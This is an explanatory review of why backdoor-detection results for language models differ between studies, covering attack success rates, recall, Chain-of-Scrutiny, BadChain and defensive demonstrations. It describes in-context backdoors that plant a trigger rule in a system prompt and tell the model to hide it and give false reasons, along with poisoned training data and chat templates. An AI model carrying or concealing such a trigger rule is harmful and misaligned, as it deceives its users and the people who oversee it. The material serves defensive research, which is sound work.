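# Why backdoor-detection results differ between papers: prompts, demonstrations, datasets and poisoning

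## What a backdoor-detection experiment measures

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, writing style or topic the attacker chooses. On other inputs, the model works as its users expect. In backdoor detection, a defender who does not know the trigger tries to identify backdoored models, inputs that contain the trigger, or training data used to plant the backdoor. Detectors that catch most backdoors in their inventors' tests sometimes catch far fewer in other teams' tests. The percentages are hard to compare without knowing what each experiment counted.

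*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple backdoor in a language model that classifies the sentiment of texts such as film reviews as positive or negative. The model works normally unless a review contains the word "Instance", in which case it answers "negative" however positive the review is.

Two measures of a backdoored model are its clean accuracy and its attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the model classifies correctly. It has to stay close to an unaltered model's accuracy, or users will notice that something is wrong. The ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Kandpal and colleagues write the attacker's aim as P[F(t(x)) = y*] ≈ 1, where x is a text, t adds the trigger to it, F is the model's prediction and y* is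 the target label. They compute the ASR only on texts whose true label differs from the target. If the target is "negative", for example, a negative review classified as negative is no evidence of a backdoor, so only positive reviews count. If 200 positive reviews receive the trigger and the model classifies 190 of them as negative, the ASR is 95%.

Some of those 190 may be ordinary mistakes. In *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that makes a model choose option C in multiple-choice questions. On AQuA, a set of mathematical problems, GPT-3.5 wrongly chose C for 28% of the questions without the trigger and 78.5% with it. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate on clean inputs.

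### Planting the backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They insert the trigger into some training samples and, in most attacks, change the label to the target. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples altered, so altering 3,000 of 100,000 reviews gives a rate of 3%. A model trained on the mixture learns the ordinary task from the clean samples and the link between trigger and target from the poisoned ones. Kandpal and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a small dataset. They added a penalty for moving the model's weights far from their original values, to preserve its other abilities.

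An in-context backdoor needs no training. Language models can pick up a task from a prompt, and a prompt for sentiment classification typically contains demonstrations and a template. Demonstrations are worked examples, such as "A great film" with the answer "Positive". The template is the fixed wording and layout around each input, such as "Input:" before the review and "Sentiment:" after it. Whoever controls the prompt can write a backdoor into it. Li and colleagues added a rule (answer C whenever the question contains the token "cf") and two demonstrations. The first was a question with its correct answer, and the second was the same question with "cf" in front and the answer C. They also told the model to hide the rule if anyone asked. GPT-4 then chose C for every triggered question in all four of their multiple-choice datasets.

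In the research literature, data poisoning is the most common way to insert a backdoor, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Attackers can also edit a model's weights directly or alter its architecture.

### Four tasks that share one name

Researchers use "detection" for four different tasks. All four yield a recall, or true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of backdoored items that the detector flags, but the items differ from task to task.

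**Finding poisoned training samples.** The defender has a dataset and wants to remove the poisoned samples, so recall is the share of those samples that the defender finds. In a typical approach described in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the defender represents each sample as a list of numbers, clusters similar samples, and keeps only the largest clusters, assuming that poisoned samples are a minority. High recall can still leave a working backdoor. If 1,000 of 100,000 samples are poisoned, a recall of 90% leaves 100 poisoned samples, about 0.1% of the data, and Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks at rates as low as 0.005%. Some researchers therefore remove the suspected samples, retrain the model and measure the remaining ASR, called the ASR under defence (ASR-D).

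In **flagging triggered inputs**, the defender inspects what users send to a model already in use. Results are counted per input, and a miss means that one attack gets through. Li and colleagues define their true positive rate (TPR) this way. Some of the terms are also used in dataset cleaning. For example, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) uses "poisoned samples" for inputs that a backdoored model should reject or answer normally.

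In whole-model detection, the defender receives a finished model and must decide whether it contains a backdoor, so the unit of measurement is one model. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, concentrated on this task because organisations often obtain models from third parties without seeing the training data. One of its test rounds contained 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) ran existing detectors on that round in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. PICCOLO, which uses trigger inversion (searching for a string that pushes clean inputs towards one label), caught 81% of the backdoored models and cleared 96% of the clean ones. A meta classifier, which learns to distinguish clean from backdoored models by training on the weights of many of each, caught 69% and cleared all the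 clean ones. Each detector's recall is calculated over the 70 backdoored models, regardless of how many sentences it processed.

**Recovering the trigger.** These experiments score each true trigger, usually with partial credit. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. They gave participants all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked for the triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes two scores. "Recall" is the similarity between each true trigger and the closest submitted trigger, averaged over the true triggers. Similarity is measured by BLEU, which scores overlap in short word sequences. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures how closely the model's output matches the target string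 when it receives the submitted trigger.

According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), many participants reached a REASR close to 1.0, but the best recall was about 0.17, and random guessing scored 0.14. These participants had found strings that worked but were not the attacker's. Chance overlaps between short phrases account for most of the 0.17, so it does not mean that anyone found 17% of the triggers.

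*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that looks for candidate triggers and then uses them to judge the model. In one case the scanner produced a string that did not resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code in the model's output. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the scan's purpose, since the result is enough to reject the model but not to identify the attacker's trigger.

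*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 defence papers. It treats malicious-sample detection and backdoor detection as separate tasks and lists the lack of standard terms as an open problem.

### Counting the catches

Suppose that a detector inspects 1,000 inputs, 100 of which contain a trigger.

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs | 88 (true positives, TP) | 12 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
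| Clean inputs | 90 (false positives, FP) | 810 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

Three rates follow from the counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 88 / 100 = 88%
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN) = 90 / 900 = 10%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 88 / 178 = 49%

Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a detector that flags everything scores 100%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are truly backdoored, depends on both the detector and the proportion of clean inputs in the test set. If a detector correctly flags 90 backdoored inputs and has a 10% false positive rate, its precision is 50% with 900 clean inputs but 90% with 100. Researchers also differ over which items to count in the denominator of recall, such as whether to include triggered inputs on which the backdoor did not fire.

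Most detectors compute a score for each item and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise recall and FPR but never lowers either. ROC-AUC is a common summary that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure because the earlier one, cross-entropy, also penalised detectors for poorly calibrated probabilities. Users can't infer from a good ROC-AUC what recall to expect at any particular threshold.

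Measured recall is also subject to sampling error. If a detector catches a share p of n independent items, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a recall of 88% on 100 inputs, this is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.0325, or 3.25 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 82% to 94%. Two recalls near 88%, each measured on a separate set of 100 inputs, must differ by about 9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Running both detectors on the same inputs and comparing them case by case usually makes it possible to detect smaller differences.

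Models are expensive to make, so experiments on whole models test fewer of them and have wider margins. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 backdoored models in their main task, again 88%, but with a margin of about 10 points. The simple formula is also unreliable for small samples, and it wrongly gives a margin of zero at 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, runs from about 74% to 95% for 36 out of 41. Even this is probably too narrow, because twelve of the models were versions of Phi-4-mini that differed only in fine-tuning method and random seed, so they are hardly 12 independent cases.

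### One experiment, eight choices

Li and colleagues report that their detector caught 86% of triggered inputs with GPT-4 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. That figure depends on a series of experimental decisions.

The experimenters started with a source dataset, an ordinary dataset from which they made clean and triggered examples, and used the rare token "cf" as the trigger. The victim model, which carried the backdoor, was GPT-4. They planted the backdoor through the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, but for Gemini and Llama 3 they used the user's message itself.

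The detector, Chain-of-Scrutiny, is based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut from trigger to output, so a backdoored model's step-by-step reasoning will often fail to support its answer. The prompt includes one demonstration, which shows the model how to understand the question, examine every option and then conclude. The detector uses three rules instead of a numerical threshold, and flags an input if any one applies: the answer changes after the model reasons, the reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule, or the reasoning contradicts the original answer. GPT-4 scored the outputs by reading them and applying these rules. Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 19% on models without a backdoor.

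Another team could reasonably make a different choice at every step, and the choices interact. Li and colleagues note that dropping the rule about changed answers would reduce false alarms, because reasoning often changes a model's answer to a clean question too, but would also lower the TPR. The 86% is therefore a result for Chain-of-Scrutiny with a particular dataset, trigger, victim model and judge. The margin of error from the formula above covers only random variation in which questions were sampled, not the effect of changing any of the other choices.

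### Reproduction and replication

A reproduction runs the original code on the original setup and compares the numbers. A replication tests the same claim with a new implementation or new data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms similarly, but adds that a different team does the work in both cases. Usage varies. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, reserves "replicable" for new data and calls a result "robust" if it holds under a new analysis of the same data.

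A reproduction can succeed where a replication fails because it keeps every part of the experiment the same, including the faulty parts. Raff and colleagues give an example from metric learning, a branch of machine learning concerned with measuring similarity. Researchers had changed several components at once when they compared new methods with old ones, and credited the whole gain to the new methods. Anyone who reran their code would get the same misleading gain. Conversely, if a company withdraws the model used in an experiment, nobody can reproduce the exact figures, but another team may still find similar recall on a different model.

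The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on backdoored models having memorised their poisoned training examples, so that text sampled from the model reveals the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this premise on a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, which gives the premise little support in this case. But the test differed from the original work in both the trigger and the sampling method. Its trigger was a manner of speaking, while Bullwinkel and colleagues worked mainly with fixed phrases. It also sampled without any prompt, while they started with the formatting markers that precede a user's message and tried 510 sampling configurations. The result limits how far the original claim extends, but it doesn't show which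 change was responsible.

Formal replications of backdoor detectors are scarce, so most of the evidence on why results differ comes from sensitivity tests and baseline comparisons. A sensitivity test varies one choice and holds the rest constant, which isolates the effect of that choice within one setup. In a baseline comparison, researchers introducing a new detector also run older ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on their models than the original papers had claimed. Such comparisons show that a result did not carry over to a new setting, but they usually change several choices at once. The researchers also have their own detector to promote and less reason to tune the older ones well.

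## How the wording of the detection prompt changes recall

Some detectors are little more than a prompt. The defender asks the suspect model to explain an answer and looks for something wrong in the explanation, so a few lines of wording can decide whether the method works at all. Li and colleagues tested this directly by comparing Chain-of-Scrutiny (CoS), the source of the 86% figure above, with three other prompts on the same model, trigger and source dataset.

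### How Chain-of-Scrutiny works

CoS is meant for people who use a language model through a third-party service and can't inspect the model's weights. The service may have hidden attack instructions in the prompt.

The user asks a question normally, keeps the answer, then asks it again with a demonstration in front. For multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues used a business question (what to call an organisation that responds quickly to shifts in supply and demand) with a worked answer. The worked answer first names two tasks, understanding the question and analysing the options, then works through them in numbered steps, each citing the earlier step it depends on. Step 3 restates what is being asked, step 4 gives reasons for or against each of the four options, and step 5 concludes "agile organisation". The demonstration doesn't mention triggers or attacks. Users don't have to write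 it, since a language model, even the suspect one, can generate it.

When a model has to assess every option before answering, it often writes that an option other than the attacker's fits the question, which makes the conflict with its final answer visible.

In the last step, the judge (GPT-4) receives the original answer and the new reasoning, applies the three rules and returns 1 for an attack or 0 for a clean input. Li and colleagues illustrate each rule with a question that has the trigger "cf" in front:

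- The answer changes. For a question about the network layer at which a packet-filter firewall works, the model reasons its way to option D instead of the attacker's option C.
- The reasoning reveals a trigger or a special rule. For a question about electrical generators, the model works out that D is correct, then writes that it must choose C because the question contains "cf".
- The reasoning contradicts the answer. The model explains that comparing an object's actual and apparent brightness helps to estimate its distance, which is option D, but still selects C, its size.

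### Four prompts on the same benchmark

The other three prompts come from ordinary ways of getting a model to reason. In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The zero-shot version uses only an instruction, while Auto-CoT adds a demonstration whose reasoning a model generated in response to that instruction. The results are for GPT-4 on MMLU. The false positive rates come from an unattacked GPT-4 answering questions without the trigger.

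| Prompt | What it adds to the question | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A request for a reason | 6% | 11% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | "Let us think step by step:" | 30% | 28% |
| Auto-CoT | One demonstration with free-form reasoning | 10% | 10% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | One demonstration with numbered, linked steps | 86% | 19% |

Zero-shot chain of thought has a TPR of 30%, but it also flags 28% of clean inputs (last column), so it does little better than flagging inputs at random. The same is true of the Reasoning prompt and Auto-CoT. Only CoS flags triggered inputs much more often than clean ones, by 67 percentage points. The GPT-4 percentages are all whole numbers, which would fit a test of about 100 questions. At that size, the gap between 6% and 10% could easily be chance, but the gap between 30% and 86% could not.

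The attacker's instruction to hide the rule partly explains this. It also told the model to give other reasons, such as that the decision was "based on the context of the question", so it already covered a plain request for a reason. In one example, the model was asked which vitamin the body needs to make blood-clotting proteins. It chose vitamin E instead of the correct answer, vitamin K, and added a plausible remark about vitamin E's role in balancing clot formation. The judge had nothing to flag because the answer had not changed, the explanation supported it and the rule stayed hidden.

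The prompt "Let us think step by step" constrained the model's response almost as little. When asked how many people worldwide have hepatitis B, a compromised model chose 100,000 and wrote only that this seemed the most reasonable estimate.

The comparison between Auto-CoT and CoS is the most informative because both prompts contain a single demonstration that uses the same business question and goes through all four options. The demonstrations differ in layout and length, and recall was 10% with Auto-CoT but 86% with CoS. With Auto-CoT, the compromised model tended to start from option C and argue for it. Li and colleagues suggest, as a possible reason, that Auto-CoT's demonstration doesn't force the model to follow the normal order of reasoning. The comparison can't separate the effects of the numbering, the links between steps and the longer discussion of each option. Other settings mattered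 far less. CoS's recall stayed between 86% and 92% as the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, rose from 0.2 to 1, and it varied about as little when the number of demonstrations changed.

A poorly worded prompt also lowers recall more on some victim models than on others. On MMLU with GPT-3.5, zero-shot chain of thought caught 69% of triggered inputs and CoS caught 79%, with false positive rates of 25% and 28%. With Gemini, the recalls were 21% and 87%, so a team that had tested only GPT-3.5 could reasonably have concluded that the choice of prompt mattered little. Li and colleagues argue that more capable models follow the attacker's rule more strictly, so simply asking them to reason no longer stops them from following it.

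Li and colleagues ran these tests on their own method. The rival prompts were designed to improve answers, not to expose attacks, so a short prompt written for detection might do better. In a comparison closer to that, they adapted self-reflection, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, by having the model look for inconsistencies between its explanation and its answer. On the commonsense benchmark CSQA, this caught 43% of triggered inputs with a false positive rate of 28%, against 92% and 16% for CoS. The paper attributes both results to GPT-4o, but its CoS figures for GPT-4o on CSQA and a second benchmark match, to the percentage point, those it reports elsewhere for GPT-4. The two methods may therefore not have been run on the same model.

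### Changing the rules or the attack

The judge's instructions are also part of the wording. Li and colleagues expect that a judge without the rule about changed answers would have a lower TPR as well as a lower FPR. They regard the lost recall as harmless because, on the additional missed inputs, the model would have reasoned its way to the correct answer. This is true if the user adopts the new answer, but if an application has already acted on the original one, the attack has succeeded undetected.

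They don't report the experiment for multiple-choice questions, but one of their other tests provides some indirect evidence. In a task where the model joins the last letters of several words, the judge looked only for mentions of a trigger, special rule or similar condition. CoS had a recall of 52% with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini, with a false positive rate of 0% on both. This is the direction they predicted, although the task and the attack also differed.

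The attack in that test was a version of BadChain in which the attacker knows about the defence and gives the model demonstrations of plausible reasoning from the trigger to the wrong answer. On school arithmetic problems, for example, the demonstrations end by multiplying the correct result by 2.1. With GPT-4o, CoS caught 77% of the triggered arithmetic problems, and the three plain prompts caught between 42% and 45%. CoS still did best, partly because the model sometimes wrote that it was making the adjustment "based on the trigger". But the plain prompts did much better than on MMLU, where the attacker had told the model to keep quiet. A prompt's recall therefore depends as much on the attacker's instructions as on the prompt's own wording.

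### Prompts that strengthen the backdoor

The prompt for the ordinary task can also change how reliably the backdoor fires, before any detector is applied to the output. The main evidence is from 2023 and comes from models that are small by today's standards. Kandpal and colleagues planted backdoors in models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters, using a single prompt template for the poisoned examples. They then tested the models with 12 new sentiment prompts that varied the template and the label words. The attack success rate (ASR) on the largest model, GPT-J, was above 90% with all 12 prompts, while the ASRs on the smaller models varied more from prompt to prompt.

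Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) rose together across prompts, and each model's most accurate prompt also had nearly the highest ASR. Anyone who tries several prompts and keeps the most accurate is therefore likely to strengthen a hidden backdoor without knowing it.

This also affects comparisons between detectors. Two teams could start from the same poisoned weights, choose different task prompts and get different attack success rates. A detector that looks for suspicious behaviour has less to find when the backdoor fires less often. However, the correlation is an older result for plain pretrained models, and its size could be quite different in current chat models.

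### Feeding the model its own output

CoS inspects an input that already contains the trigger. Someone checking a downloaded model usually has no such input and can only try to set off the backdoor with ordinary prompts. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, compared two ways of doing this. One sends the same prompt ten times. The other, which they call self-feeding, sends the prompt once, uses the model's reply as the next input, and continues for up to ten steps. Each step is a separate query with no conversation history.

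The experiment used six open-weight models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 examples. In 1,600 of these, the reply to a request such as "show my login credentials" was the name of an attack category, such as data exfiltration. Each model was probed with 20 everyday prompts, including "Hello" and "How do I make coffee?", and a keyword check searched the replies for attack labels. Self-feeding exposed a backdoor in 23 of the 120 model-prompt pairs (19%), and repetition in one (0.8%).

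Repetition worked only on Mistral with the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help", which closely resembles the training examples and set off the backdoor all ten times. The starting prompt also mattered under self-feeding, even though the later inputs came from the model. The credentials prompt and "How do I fix my computer?" each worked on three of the six models, while seven of the 20 starting prompts worked on none.

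The transcripts suggest why the loop works. A chain on Mistral began with "What is Python?" and turned into a series of offers to help. At step 8 the model wrote a request for database credentials, and at step 9, given that request as input, it produced the attack label. Hasan and Hossain explain that self-feeding puts the model's output where a user's message would normally go, so the model starts writing user messages itself. In their training data, 80% of user messages were triggers, so the model eventually writes one and then responds to it.

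If the loop does depend on triggers dominating the training data, its recall could be much lower at realistic poisoning rates. Hasan and Hossain put those rates at 1–3% but did not test the method in that range.

They also count detections per model, and by that measure self-feeding found five of the six backdoors. With only six models, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Gemma-3 never gave an attack label under either method. The Llama-3.2 result is doubtful because self-feeding set off the keyword check once on the backdoored version and twice on the clean one. Both false alarms came from the word "surveillance" in harmless text, once in a list of uses for image recognition. The one detection on the backdoored version was also in the surveillance category, in a chain that began with "What is AI?", so it may be a false alarm too.

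Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five model-level detections, but it would also have reduced the number of successful pairs from 23 to 13. Hasan and Hossain recommend this shorter chain, but they chose it using the same data, so it needs testing on new models.

### Chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation as one long string. Its chat template marks where the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Users rarely see these markers, but they surround every detection prompt and can work as a detection prompt on their own.

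The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues gives the suspect model the markers that precede a user's message, but no message. The model then generates one, often with a reply, and a backdoored model frequently reproduces a whole poisoned example. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 such texts from twelve backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and scored how similar each was in meaning to the examples used to plant the backdoor, with 1 as the maximum. Among matches scoring above 0.7, the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The models also leaked a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

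The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, cuts them into short candidates and places each one before a set of ordinary prompts. When a candidate is a likely trigger, the model processes it largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes more predictable and differs from the output without it. The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

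The scanner takes every candidate from leaked text, so it can't recover a trigger if the template's opening markers don't make the model leak any. Differences in the template are therefore a plausible reason why teams' results disagree. Missing markers and a different kind of trigger are both possible reasons for the low yield in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Testing one backdoored model with its own markers, with another model family's markers and with no markers would show how much the template affects the results.

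Self-feeding may depend on the template in a similar way, since both methods make the model write the user's side of the conversation. Hasan and Hossain's guesses for why Gemma-3 never revealed its backdoor include template effects and weaker memorisation during fine-tuning.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of the scanner work, lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed output, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model. It checks the weights for backdoors but doesn't check for malicious code, which is left to conventional malware scanning. Chat templates are therefore outside its scope, because they are executable code that loads automatically with a model (*Inference-Time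 Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026). In that paper's tests on 18 models, poisoned templates cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was present.

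## How many demonstrations are shown, and which ones

A prompt can contain demonstrations from both an attacker and a defender. The attacker's demonstrations plant an in-context backdoor, while the defender's are meant to expose a backdoor or steer the model back to correct answers. When Li and colleagues tested Chain-of-Scrutiny (CoS) on GPT-4, they put two attacker demonstrations in the system prompt and one defender demonstration with the user's question. Changing either set changes the experiment, even with the same model, trigger and questions.

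### One to five demonstrations in Chain-of-Scrutiny

Li and colleagues varied the number of defensive demonstrations from one to five on MMLU. Recall stayed between 84% and 92%, and the false positive rate between 12% and 19%. They conclude that CoS is robust to the number of demonstrations and that one is enough.

Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of test questions. If there were about 100, as GPT-4's whole-number percentages suggest, the results from five separate samples would have an average range of about 7.6 points even if the number of demonstrations had no effect. (The expected range of five normally distributed values is 2.33 standard deviations, here 2.33 × 3.25 points.) The reported range is 8 points. For the false positive rate, chance alone would produce a range of about 8 points, and the reported range is 7. The ranges expected from chance would be somewhat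 smaller if all five runs used the same questions.

The test found no effect of the number of demonstrations, but it could easily have missed a modest one. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 86% and 90% would require about 1,000 questions per setting. The test is still good evidence against a very large effect, such as the 76-point gap between Auto-CoT and CoS.

The test's result for Gemini is less clear. Li and colleagues ran the test on both models but report only one pair of ranges. Gemini's false positive rate in the main experiment, which used one demonstration, was 26%. That is outside the reported range, so the range may describe only GPT-4. Gemini's recall figures are multiples of 0.25%, which would fit a test of 400 questions. With that many questions, chance would produce a range of only about 4 points, so an 8-point range would suggest that the number of demonstrations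 matters a little.

### Demonstrations that correct a backdoored model

*Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations for a different purpose. The defender has a model with a backdoor in its weights and can't retrain it, so they place correctly labelled examples in front of every query, hoping the model will follow the examples instead of the trigger.

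They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three classification datasets with a poisoning rate of 10%. SST-2 contains film reviews with two labels, Tweet Emotion has four labels, and TREC-coarse sorts questions into six types. The triggers were rare tokens such as "cf", a fixed sentence ("I watched this 3D movie"), a biblical writing style and an unusual sentence structure. The defender chose the demonstrations in one of three ways:

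- Random: clean examples drawn at random from each class.
- Similar: clean examples whose numerical representations are closest to that of the query, as computed by a model called SimCSE.
- Self-reasoning: randomly drawn examples to which ChatGPT had added an explanation of the label.

The table shows the ASR for each method with five demonstrations per class, averaged here over the four triggers.

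| Dataset | No defence | Random | Similar | Self-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92% | 43% | 49% | 33% |
| Tweet Emotion | 59% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| TREC-coarse | 88% | 12% | 15% | 3% |

Self-reasoning had the lowest or joint lowest ASR of the three in 11 of the 12 dataset-trigger combinations. However, the averages don't show the large differences between triggers. With self-reasoning, the fixed sentence still worked on 53% of the SST-2 reviews but on only 0.2% of the TREC questions.

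Similar examples did worse than random ones in eight of the 12 combinations, which Mo and colleagues had not expected. They tried four other ways of finding similar examples on SST-2, and none clearly beat SimCSE. For rare tokens, the ASR was between 20% and 30% with all five methods. With one of them, Contriever, the ASRs for the other three triggers were 99.01%, 69.08% and 100%, the same to two decimal places as without any defence. Either the demonstrations it retrieved had no effect or, more probably, someone copied the wrong numbers into the table.

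Mo and colleagues credit the success of self-reasoning to showing the model correct reasoning. But in their sample prompt, the label comes before the reason ("This sentence is considered Negative because..."), so the model answers before it explains anything. The format is another possible explanation. The poisoned model learned the backdoor while responding to a bare instruction and input, and asking it for a full sentence may take it further from those conditions.

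One of their later experiments, with Llama 3 8B, fits this explanation. They gave the model no demonstrations and had it describe the query before classifying it. On SST-2 with rare-token triggers, this reduced the ASR from 99.7% to 9.7%, while random demonstrations reduced it only to 57%. Describing the query also worked better than random demonstrations for the fixed-sentence and unusual-sentence-structure triggers, but slightly worse for biblical style.

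The demonstrations don't have to come from the same task. For the same Llama 3 models, Mo and colleagues built a pool of examples from 28 other tasks and selected those that a smaller model judged most useful for each query. With these examples, the ASR against biblical style was 11%, compared with 32% for random film reviews. Against rare tokens it was 76%, compared with 57%. Clean accuracy in the rare-token case fell from 96% to 72%, although they describe the effect on clean inputs as small.

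The number of demonstrations had a more regular effect. Mo and colleagues tried one to five randomly selected examples per class on Llama 2 and found that the ASR generally fell as the number rose, while clean accuracy changed little. Their "five-shot" means five per class, or ten demonstrations for SST-2 and 30 for TREC. In CoS, five demonstrations means five in total, so the two tests overlap much less than readers might expect from the labels.

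The order of the demonstrations matters too. When Mo and colleagues grouped the Tweet Emotion demonstrations by class instead of shuffling them, the defence generally became weaker. They attribute this to recency bias, a model's tendency to favour a label that appears repeatedly near the end of the prompt. A paper that reports only the number of demonstrations therefore leaves out which ones were used and in what order, both of which can change the result.

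Defensive demonstrations can also reduce accuracy for ordinary users. With self-reasoning and the rare-token backdoor, clean accuracy on TREC fell from 97% to 91%. Mo and colleagues traced losses of this kind to fine-tuning without demonstrations. The accuracy of a model fine-tuned without them fell on TREC from 97% with no demonstrations at test time to 93% with one random demonstration per class and 90% with five. When the fine-tuning examples included demonstrations, accuracy rose from 83% with none at test time to 98% with five per class. The effect of adding demonstrations at test time therefore depends on how the model was trained, which a defender using a third-party service often can't know.

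### Why a corrected answer is not a detection

CoS returns a verdict on each input, whereas a model given defensive demonstrations returns only its answer. Random demonstrations cut the ASR for rare tokens on SST-2 from 99% to 17%, so most of the attacks no longer worked, but the defender still didn't learn which inputs contained a trigger or whether the model had a backdoor. The 82-point fall in ASR therefore can't be treated as a detection recall of 82%.

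Mo and colleagues didn't test their method as a detector, but a defender could use it as one by asking each question with and without demonstrations and flagging any change in the answer, much like the first rule of CoS. In the SST-2 example, at least 82% of the triggered reviews must have changed from the attacker's label to another one, so the detector would have caught at least that many. Its false positive rate is harder to infer. On TREC, clean accuracy fell by 7 points with random demonstrations, so at least 7% of clean answers changed. The true share could be much higher, because changes from one wrong answer to another, or from wrong to right, would also be flagged.

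### The attacker's demonstrations

The best evidence on the attacker's side comes from *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which planted in-context backdoors using demonstrations with worked reasoning. A share of these demonstrations contained the trigger and ended in a wrong answer. The paper varied that share on six benchmarks with GPT-4 and measured the ASR on 20 random samples of 20 questions for each setting.

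On five benchmarks, the attack success rate generally rose with the share of backdoored demonstrations. On CSQA, where the prompt had seven demonstrations, the rate fell when four or five of them were backdoored and recovered when more were. The confidence intervals were narrow, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The dip occurred only with GPT-4. It remained when Xiang and colleagues changed which of the seven demonstrations carried the trigger, but disappeared when they used seven completely different demonstrations. They replaced the original ones in turn and traced the dip to a single question, about where to find a sloth that isn't afraid of being hunted. They suspect this question is connected to GPT-4's training data, but they could not check because OpenAI gives outsiders access to the model only through its online service.

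The main results of Xiang and colleagues suggest the same thing. The dip appeared with a non-word trigger, and four was one of the numbers of backdoored demonstrations at which it occurred. When they used a phrase as the trigger and backdoored four of the seven CSQA demonstrations, the ASR was 99.7%, so the number four evidently doesn't make the attack fail by itself.

The number of backdoored demonstrations still matters, but its effect depends on the model. GPT-4's clean accuracy fell to near zero on all six benchmarks when a large share of the demonstrations were backdoored, presumably because the prompt no longer showed the model what to do without the trigger. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, however, GPT-3.5 had a clean accuracy of 69% even when all eight demonstrations were backdoored in the non-word version of the attack, compared with 72% without an attack.

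In BadChain, Xiang and colleagues chose the number of backdoored demonstrations separately for each model. On GSM8K with the non-word trigger, they backdoored four of the eight demonstrations for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, six for Llama 2 and all eight for GPT-3.5. Anyone who reuses BadChain with one fixed number for every model therefore runs the original attack on some models and a modified one on others. Saying that a later benchmark used "more" backdoored demonstrations than the original is meaningful only for a named model.

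Li and colleagues changed BadChain's demonstrations when they used the attack to test CoS. For arithmetic problems, they used five demonstrations, three of them backdoored, with both GPT-4o and Gemini. They also changed the content. In the original attack, the clean demonstrations included worked solutions too, but in this version they gave only the final answer, so worked reasoning appeared only alongside the trigger. This may affect how readily the model reveals the attacker's rule when a defender asks it to reason. The 77% recall of CoS on those problems with GPT-4o applies to this variant, and a test against the original demonstrations could reasonably give a different figure.

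These choices can also affect false alarms. If nearly every demonstration is backdoored and the model gives the attacker's answer even to questions without a trigger, a detector that looks for suspicious reasoning will probably flag many of those questions. Li and colleagues would not have seen this, because they measured false positive rates on models that nobody had attacked.

### When the content changes but the number doesn't help

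Xiang and colleagues also tested demonstrations in which the answer to a triggered question was wrong but no reasoning step connected it to the trigger. On GSM8K with GPT-4, the ASR was 4.8%, compared with 97% when the demonstrations included such a step. Without the step, the ASR never exceeded 18.3% on any model or benchmark, even when a larger share of the demonstrations was backdoored.

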